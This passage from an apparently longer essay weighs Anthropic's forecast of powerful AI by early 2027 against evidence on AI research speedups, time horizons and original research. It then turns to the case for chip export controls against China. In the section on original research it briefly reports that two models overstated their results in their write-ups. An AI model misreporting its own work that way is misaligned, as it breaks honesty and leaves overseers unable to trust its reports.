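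Favaro and Clark accept the general point that the slow parts of a process limit how much anyone gains by speeding up the rest, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into this limit because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview about self-improvement, Dwarkesh Patel described a related doubt he had long held, that a shortage of compute and of data from human experts would hold back even AI as intelligent as people.

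Some experimental evidence suggests that newer models speed up research work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and that task is close to the best case for AI because it can be scored by timing the script. Anthropic uses a similar exercise to test each new Claude model working alone. The average speedup of the code rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

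### From "a few years" to early 2027

Favaro and Clark described how the exponential trend could end. The curves might start to flatten, chips or electricity might run short, or the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data. In the last case, further progress would require an idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind all the leading models. They thought a stall was unlikely because none of the curves they could measure had flattened yet.

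Even if all four premises are true, they don't point to early 2027. "A few years" from January 2026 could mean 2028 or 2030. Getting a date from a rate of progress also requires knowing how much progress is left to make, and Amodei never estimated that. He described watching progress from inside Anthropic, including models a few months from release, and feeling "the clock ticking down". His experience is informative because he sees models that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check it, and seeing new models a few months early is little help in predicting the year after.

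### Greenblatt's month-by-month test

In his November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to supply details that Amodei had left out. He took Anthropic to mean that powerful AI had about a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first third of 2027. He then asked what people should see before then, so that they could start judging the forecast before mid-2027.

He assumed that developers would finish training powerful AI at the start of March 2027, without any sudden breakthrough, and worked backward. He took the order of events from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and compressed its timeline to about 60 percent of the original length. The speedups in the table are for research engineers, the people who write and run the software for AI experiments.

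| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI could do alone inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90 percent of those that take a few weeks |
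| December 2026 | Not needed as a test | All or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed as a test | All or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not needed as a test | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6 percent, mainly because of the trend in METR's time horizons. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. On the trend he used, the 50 percent horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the 80 percent horizon only three. He expected horizons about half as long on real work inside AI companies, where tasks are messier. A model would then complete about half of the day-long tasks there, which is far short of replacing every engineer.

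He also expected delays after that. The last few skills might be unusually hard to train, and powerful AI might still be one to four years away once engineering was fully automated.

The counterargument he found most sympathetic was that AI could barely do independent programming 18 months earlier and was now decent at it, so another 18 months might be enough for full automation, whatever a fitted curve implied. This made him less certain, but he thought that even if engineering were fully automated by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

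He himself predicted that research engineers would work about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026 and about twice as fast by early 2027. He expected AI by then to succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a full working day. His forecast for December 2026 thus roughly matches what the table shows for March 2026.

### Where Greenblatt was too slow

Critics replied that Greenblatt had chosen the wrong trend. Time horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven, and at that rate they would reach three days by December 2026. Greenblatt answered that the timeline in the table required a doubling in less than a month, while he expected one about every five and a half months.

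The critics were right about the pace of AI progress. Favaro and Clark estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months, and put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. METR then found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its task set. AI had therefore reached Greenblatt's end-of-year figure by about April.

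In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt that spring roughly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a little under 30. His biggest mistake had been to underestimate AI on software that needs few new ideas and whose quality a program can easily check. He had expected AI's time horizon on such software to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100.

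He traced this to a simple loop, in which the AI writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests and tries again. A bad decision does little harm because the tests catch it. On each of two large software projects of his own, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after he had spent an hour or two writing instructions. On an AI research problem that people had already worked hard on, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They lacked good ideas there and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

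Greenblatt became much more impressed by AI during 2026 but still didn't agree with Anthropic's date, because he thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to work alone. His median for when a leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 was early 2031. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who devised that milestone, had a median of early 2030. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts at practically any remote work, which is closer to powerful AI, was about three and a half years after his median for Cotra's milestone.

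He said he would shorten these forecasts radically if he came to believe Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. Even then, his median for the earlier milestone would have been late 2028, about two and a half years away at the time.

### Intellect

Mathematics is the clearest success. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, followed the next day. OpenAI has also announced results on old problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

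Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open research problems in mathematics, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Proving unsolved theorems was Amodei's first example of what powerful AI could do.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. However, the problems were well defined, so the test didn't measure the ability to work out which calculations are worth doing, which is largely what physicists win Nobel Prizes for.

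Anthropic's list requires this level in "most disciplines", including biology and engineering as well as mathematics and computer science. AI has clearly reached it in mathematics and the more mathematical parts of computer science. In physics, AI has reached it for calculation. An equally convincing result in biology would be a discovery on the scale of CRISPR, the kind Amodei feared AI might be slow to make. AI therefore partly meets the intellectual criterion, and does so by a wide margin in the fields where it has reached this level.

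### Days of independent work

Outside benchmarks, AI is much less reliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff gave its agents, including tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 percent of these two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

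Greenblatt assumed much more in his table. One of his examples for June 2026 was that AI would usually succeed at writing efficient, production-ready software for running a large model on an unfamiliar chip. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of their tasks in the same field.

Models with time horizons of 16 hours or more fail at about half of these shorter jobs, perhaps because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas a job inside a company often depends on knowing a huge codebase and what colleagues want. Greenblatt guessed that this difference would make time horizons on company work two or three times shorter. OpenAI's figure of 46 percent, if close enough to half, suggests a factor of at least four, though the 16-hour figure is for an Anthropic model.

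By this measure, even Greenblatt was a little too optimistic, since he expected AI to complete most day-long tasks by early 2027. But his prediction was about engineering tasks, and OpenAI measured research tasks. Anthropic's figures are also better than OpenAI's. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and engineers could choose what to ask for.

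Extrapolating from April at one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon would be about 64 hours, or eight working days, by December. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Whether AI meets the criterion depends on how one reads Amodei's phrase "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks", which Greenblatt noticed is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI keeps working for that long, or that a person would need that long. AI agents already do both on suitable software projects. If the standard is what an employer would expect of a good employee across ordinary assignments, they fall well short, because they finish fewer than half of a morning's tasks.

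### Original research

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the most direct test of whether AI can invent something new in its own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model must try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

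Anthropic had obtained a very different result in April, when it asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from zero, the weak model's unaided performance, to 100 percent, perfect supervision. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

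Both tests gave the agents a number to improve, so easy scoring can't explain the difference. The difference in human competition probably explains some of it. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, while Epoch compared agents with a technique good enough to publish, which came after an unknown number of failed ideas from its inventors and everyone else working on the problem. Epoch's comparison is harsher but also more relevant, because a Nobel laureate's best idea beat a great many others.

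In an Anthropic study of research judgment, Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a company researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

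### Computers and laboratories

Anthropic's 2025 list required only that a model "can navigate" the interfaces available to someone doing digital work. Models probably meet that condition, since they operate browsers, files and programs every day. It is less clear that they meet the essay's stricter condition of having more skill than the most capable humans.

Epoch tested models on its own employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where they had to find the relevant context and use the right tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 percent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers their successors and reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Greenblatt's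 months-long successes, by contrast, mostly involved software that an AI can build by typing commands, without looking at a screen or moving a mouse.

Control of laboratory equipment is the easiest item on the list to meet literally. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023), GPT-4 planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. If an instrument takes instructions from a computer, a model that writes code can operate it. Running a good series of experiments is much harder, because it requires the same judgment that AI lacked in Epoch's research test.

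### Ahead of the laureates in mathematics, behind in training AI

These results leave it unclear whether a system would count as powerful AI if it could prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but could not invent a good training method.

Nobody has shown that one system fits both halves of the description. An unreleased OpenAI model did much of the mathematics, whereas Epoch tested public models. Epoch also tested two newer models, but these already had information about the human technique, so their better scores are weak evidence that they can invent one. A model that can prove the local smoothing conjecture might also be good at designing training methods.

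If it isn't, there is still a case for saying yes, because a Nobel laureate in medicine couldn't invent a training method either. Anthropic also wrote "most disciplines", and the study of training methods is a small part of one discipline.

The case for saying no depends on why the system fails. A computer can check a proof step by step at almost no cost, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Testing a training method takes expensive experiments, whose results can mislead, and the researcher has to choose the few ideas worth testing. Most of biology and much of engineering are like that. Greenblatt's experience supports this argument. The largest drop in performance he saw was between tasks that an AI can cheaply check for itself and tasks that only its trainers can check.

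So failure at training methods is a bad sign for most of the fields on Anthropic's list, and "no" is the better answer. That answer also fits the purpose of the forecast, because Amodei's early date relies on AI speeding up the development of its successors. A system that can't find better ways to train AI would do less of that. Such a system could still matter enormously to a government, since new results in cryptography might be enough to worry an intelligence agency.

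The events of late 2026 cast doubt on Amodei's claim to Patel that everyone would know when powerful AI had arrived. AI has already done some of the things he used to describe powerful AI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is close to doing the rest.

### What early 2027 could still settle

The window in Anthropic's web announcement closes at the end of March 2027. On Greenblatt's timeline, AI should already be doing virtually all research engineering. OpenAI's main reported result is that its agents complete almost half of a set of short tasks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". If the success rate keeps rising as it did between March and October, it will be a little over 60 percent by March 2027. The announcement's forecast would need a sudden jump to come true,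 and a 6 percent chance now looks, if anything, too high.

Such a jump would be believable if a new model matched a human training technique it had never seen, met Epoch's standard for an employee, or completed most of OpenAI's tasks that take a person several days. A proof of another famous theorem would be much weaker evidence, because AI has already satisfied the mathematics part of the definition. Developers might also have a much stronger model that they haven't released, although Greenblatt expected public evidence of powerful AI to follow soon after its creation.

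If nothing like this has happened by July 1, 2027, the forecast will be clearly wrong by Greenblatt's test. Anthropic could fairly reply that its submission gave only an earliest date, and that the forecast period runs until the end of 2027. Its firmer predictions, for January 2029 and the end of 2030, would still be untested.

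## Export controls on chips

Amodei relied most directly on his forecast date when he called for export controls. If powerful AI was coming in 2026 or 2027, he argued, China would have too little time to make or smuggle the chips it needed, so US decisions about chips could determine which countries had powerful AI first. Since then, his argument about how many chips a developer needs has become harder to defend, while his argument about how far behind China is in making chips has held up better.

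### The four requests

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government to:

- bring Nvidia's H20 chip under export controls;
- make countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the US government before they host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies;
- lower the number of chips, then 1,700 H100s, that buyers in many countries could order without a US review;
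- increase enforcement funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

A country that signed such an agreement would align its export controls with those of the United States, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

The figure of 1,700 came from the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and a few other countries could buy none. Most of the world fell into Tier 2 and faced caps on imports. Orders from Tier 2 countries for fewer than 1,700 H100s needed no review and did not count against the caps, so a smuggler could have placed one small order after another. Anthropic wanted to leave the choice of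 a new number to the four-agency committee that reviews buyers, which would weigh the smuggling risk against the burden on ordinary trade.

Anthropic attached no date to any of these requests. It wrote that controls would slow adversaries' development of powerful AI and help the United States keep a durable lead. About five weeks earlier, in his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei had given the reasoning that connects controls to a date.

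### From the date to the controls

Amodei's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to make.
2. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. China cannot make enough competitive chips by then, and if the United States enforces its controls well, China cannot buy or smuggle them either.
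4. AI can help to make even smarter AI, so a temporary lead might become a durable one.
5. Export controls are therefore the most important factor in whether only the United States and its allies have such AI, or China has it too.

He called the two outcomes a unipolar and a bipolar world. He did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced, because even if both sides had equally good AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its large industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead in everything. He added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, but that it should still get the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

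The forecast date matters most to Amodei's premise that China can't get millions of good chips by then. He doesn't believe China can be denied them forever. In January 2026 he wrote that denying China chips could slow it down for a few years at most, because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips". Controls could therefore decide who has powerful AI if it arrives within those few years, but probably not if it arrives well after them.

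In the same essay he said he also wanted a lead so that democratic countries could "spend" it on building powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. In February 2025 he had told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, that he still worried about a race and saw no conflict between that worry and export controls. In May 2026 Anthropic linked the two, saying that if Chinese developers are close behind, US and Chinese companies will feel more pressure to release models before taking sensible safety measures.

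### Thousands of chips or millions

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026) disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which discusses how developers might measure progress in order to slow it. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

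It is easy to convert this into chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. If they get 40 percent of that in practice, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

Buying 32,000 H100s at the price in Anthropic's submission would cost about $750 million. Renting them for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. Both figures are far below the tens of billions of dollars in Amodei's first premise.

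The result also makes Anthropic's thresholds look loose. Nineteen orders of just under 1,700 H100s would supply enough chips for the whole training run, and none of the orders would have needed a review. Without signing any agreement, a country could host a data center with 50,000 H100s that could finish the run in about 58 days. Amodei cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation in January 2025, although some were weaker versions made for China.

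Powerful AI may need more than 32,000 chips, for two reasons. First, Kaplan was describing "most" models, and the exceptions may be the best ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. On the same assumptions, those runs would need about 96,000 and 480,000 H100s for 90 days. Second, none of these models clearly counts as powerful AI, so one that does might need many more chips.

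But even Nesov's guess for the next model is fewer than half a million chips, so "millions of chips" now looks too high for a single training run.

The claim seems much more plausible for a whole company. A developer also runs thousands of experiments, makes training data, abandons some models partway through and serves its customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. At $2 an hour, $8.9 billion would rent about a million H100s for six months. This is only a rough equivalent, because Anthropic uses several types of chip at different prices. The $140 million training run would be less than 2 percent of that spending.

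Other estimates also suggest that Amodei was right when he predicted that several US companies would have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, and estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If both figures applied at the same time, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of two to three million H100s.

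Amodei drew this distinction in 2025, when people were marveling at DeepSeek's report that it had trained a model for $6 million. He pointed out that the company's chips were worth about $1 billion, and that both DeepSeek and its American rivals needed far more chips for research than to train their best-known models.

But a company that follows others needs less research, because it already knows which approaches worked and can often read how. Anthropic's million chips are what a leader uses to find new methods, while the 32,000 are closer to what a follower would need if it already had them. The number China needs is somewhere between the two and depends on how well American companies keep their secrets, which chip controls can do little about.

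Anthropic has not been consistent about how much AI progress depends on compute. In its May 2026 paper on China, it wrote that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come "from simply using more" compute. In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. He also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

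The two statements are compatible if more compute leads to better algorithms. Anthropic argued in May that it does, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce more improvements. Kaplan likewise still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On this view, controls limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run but no longer prevent them from training a strong model. This is a weaker claim than the one Amodei made in January 2025.

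Kaplan's figures support Anthropic's request about the H20, which it based on the chip's usefulness for reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical results from the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's o3 also outscored GPT-4.5, 149 to 137, despite doing worse in the first stage. If so much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a chip that is mediocre for the first stage can still be very useful to a rival.

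### What China can make, smuggle, rent and copy

China's own chips are the smallest of the four sources for now. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage could halve without Huawei producing less, for example if Nvidia doubled its output while Huawei's stayed level.

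The causes are mostly in manufacturing. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Anthropic also wants to tighten controls on an older generation of machines, including their repair and maintenance.

For every ten million H100s' worth of chips that Nvidia makes, 4 percent is equivalent to 400,000 H100s, twelve times as many as the training run above requires. By these figures, China will be far behind the United States, but it may still have enough chips to train a very capable model.

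Amodei thought in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move. Anthropic later cited a federal case between those two figures, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $23,500 per chip, that would be at most about 106,000 H100s, and probably far fewer, because servers contain other expensive parts and newer chips cost more. If the charges are true, one group may have moved enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, but nowhere near a million.

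Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their best models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This was legal because US controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote use, but Anthropic still described the gap as open in May.

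Anthropic's request for agreements with host countries would not have closed this gap. A government that adopted US export controls would have had the same gap, and measures against smuggling don't stop anyone from renting chips. Plenty of compute is available to rent, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. The 32,000 chips in the calculation above are less than 0.2 percent of the world's total.

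The last source is other companies' models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and gains much of its ability at far lower cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which get around American developers' bans on access from China. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Chip controls affect distillation only indirectly, by limiting the compute that the copying company still needs. Anthropic therefore wants a law that makes the practice clearly illegal and lets American companies share information about it.

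Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it helps a company catch up much more than get ahead. A company can also use smuggled and rented chips for original research. All three help explain why Anthropic put the American lead at only "at least several months" in 2026, after more than three years of controls.

Amodei assumed that China could not get millions of chips. Nobody has shown that it has, but the assumption matters less if a strong model takes only tens or hundreds of thousands. By 2026 Anthropic was relying more on the two countries' relative compute, citing an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, American developers would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

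### How long a lead would last

Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government stops both the evasion of chip controls and distillation. It doesn't show how it arrived at that range, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any given result by a factor of 4 each year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, and that both countries learn of the methods at the same time. A country with one-eleventh of the compute must then wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of 11:

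delay in years = log(11) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.7

That is a delay of about 21 months. If both countries also double their compute every year, the requirement falls eightfold a year relative to the compute each has, and the delay shrinks to 14 months. If it falls twentyfold a year, the delay is less than 10 months. So the same ratio of chips gives a shorter lead when AI advances faster, although more progress happens in each month of that lead.

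The assumption that both countries learn of new methods at the same time understates the American lead. If American companies kept a method secret for six months, the lead would be up to six months longer, though distillation would shorten it.

Public comparisons may also understate the lead, because they cover only released models. 凤凰网 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its internal index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

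Amodei claimed only that such a lead might last, because AI can help to build better AI. Greenblatt's estimates from earlier in 2026 suggest that this effect made progress at Anthropic between 1.18 and 1.75 times as fast. Against a rival with no such help, the lower figure would add about two months to a lead each year and the higher one nine. But Chinese companies also use AI for research, including American models, so the lead would grow only to the extent that American companies had better models or more compute to run them on. Even two months a year may therefore be too high.

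Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has a more basic objection. He has argued from the history of earlier technologies that countries gain power more by spreading a new technology through their economies than by inventing it first. Anthropic accepts part of this, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. But it replies that model capability matters most. This is plausible for hacking or weapons design, where one very good system can do a great deal, and less convincing for economic growth.

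In June 2026 Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Anthropic forecasts a lead of one to two years, so even if the comparison is right, controls would not produce an advantage that large unless the lead kept growing.

Amodei's plan to "spend" the lead on safety makes this harder. Suppose the United States is 21 months ahead and uses 12 of them to test its systems and make them safe. It would have nine months left, and would have given up a year in which its AI could have extended the lead. Amodei therefore has to trade some of the advantage for a safer transition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he acknowledged that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

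404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* describes Amodei's alternatives as an American dystopia and a Chinese one, and argues that other outcomes are possible. That is a fair criticism of the 2025 essay, which discusses only two outcomes. Amodei's later essays give more attention to how democratic governments and AI companies could abuse powerful AI, and he now wants a coalition of democracies that most of the world could eventually join.

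### US policy since March 2025

The Trump administration granted Anthropic's H20 request within weeks. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

In May the Commerce Department announced that it was scrapping the Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to start complying with it. This removed the 1,700-chip exemption, which Anthropic had wanted to tighten, but also the framework on which it had hoped to build agreements with other countries. Officials instead made individual deals, which still traded chips for security promises but had no fixed threshold. In November 2025 they allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

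The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the U.S. government would approve sales, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

That December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 let exporters apply for licenses case by case. It required testing in the United States and capped sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, which Anthropic had asked the government to ban ten months before the rule.

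Amodei responded that month by saying such sales were like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He wanted the United States to sell China no chips, chipmaking machines or data centers, which went well beyond what Anthropic had requested in March 2025.

By June 2026 Amodei's hopes rested largely on Congress. He called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". OVERWATCH would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. MATCH would press allied countries to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. The government was meanwhile allowing sales of American chips but acting against the use of distillation to copy American models. The White House had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it.

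### If powerful AI comes late

Supporters of chip sales have mostly argued about the long-run effects of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors more determination and more government support. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have an interest in the matter.

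David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the H20 decision that July. He argued that if Nvidia could sell a weaker chip in China, Huawei would not have the whole Chinese market to itself and would have less money to expand and compete abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on Huawei's without extra work, so each year of sales makes switching harder.

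Nvidia's best chips come from factories in Taiwan. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has argued that China would lose more by attacking the island if Chinese companies depended on those factories too. He would rather restrict the machines China needs to build its own chip industry than the finished chips.

These arguments get stronger the later powerful AI arrives. A ban reduces China's supply of chips immediately, while any boost it gives Huawei takes years to increase production. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would leave China with fewer chips in total than American sales would until 2033, and with more after that. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, China would have fewer chips when they matter most, whereas if it arrives in 2036, China would have more chips and no reliance on American suppliers.

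Nobody knows the real crossover year, or whether there is one, but it could be close to some serious forecasts of powerful AI. Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that beats top experts at practically any remote work was about mid-2034. Someone who accepted that forecast and the hypothetical 2033 crossover should have real doubts about the ban. The same crossover would give someone who expected powerful AI by 2028 no reason to doubt it.

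In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI would very likely arrive while China still lagged in chipmaking. He added in a footnote that refusing to sell chips to China would be right "even if the timeline to powerful AI were substantially longer". He argued that China was determined to develop its own chips regardless, so sales could not make it dependent on American ones and would only help it in the meantime.

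If he is right that sales make no difference to China's progress, there is no crossover year, and the case for a ban doesn't depend on the forecast. Some good evidence supports his view. Anthropic points out that China launched its major programs to support chipmaking years before the controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. When the United States offered the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of getting them addicted.

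Limited production may also have kept Huawei from benefiting much from the extra demand so far. Amodei and Pottinger noted in January 2025 that Huawei seemed unable to make enough chips even for Chinese customers. If a company already sells every chip it can make, gaining customers who have lost their other supplier won't raise its output much. To make more, Huawei needs better machines and more memory, which the United States restricts separately.

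Over ten years, though, revenue that would have gone to Nvidia can pay for Huawei's research, and a large group of captive customers gives programmers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips. Even if China's determination is fixed, its budget and its engineers' experience can grow. So Amodei's footnote is probably right for a delay of a few years but doubtful for a delay of ten or more.

He also seems unsure how long China will need. He wrote in one footnote that China would take "many years" to develop its chip industry, and in another that controls could slow its AI for a few years at most. Both could be true if China can build chips good enough for powerful AI long before it can match Nvidia. In that case, controls can decide the outcome only during the shorter period.

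Amodei's two claims therefore depend on the date in different ways. His claim that the United States shouldn't sell China its best chips holds only if powerful AI arrives before any harm from a ban outweighs the benefit, and arrival in 2029 or 2030 would support it almost as well as arrival in 2027. His claim that controls are "the most important determinant" of who has powerful AI depends on it arriving while Chinese factories are still far behind. On the estimate for Huawei, they will still be far behind in 2027 and probably for two or three years after that, but saying the same of 2035 would be a guess.

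If powerful AI doesn't arrive until the mid-2030s, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines will have mattered far more than anything the government did about the H20 chip. An AI chip sold in 2026 will be badly out of date in five or six years, but a machine that makes chips can run for well over a decade. All four of Anthropic's requests in March 2025 concerned finished chips. By May 2026 it was listing gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines alongside smuggling and foreign data centers.

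## Government capacity to test AI models

If the government develops the capacity to test AI models before it needs to, it wastes some money but does little other harm. Anthropic's requests on testing therefore depend less on when powerful AI arrives than a ban on chip sales does, since a ban could eventually strengthen Chinese chipmakers. The testing requests also rely on a separate forecast about dangerous abilities, part of which came true early.

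### The four requests

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to:

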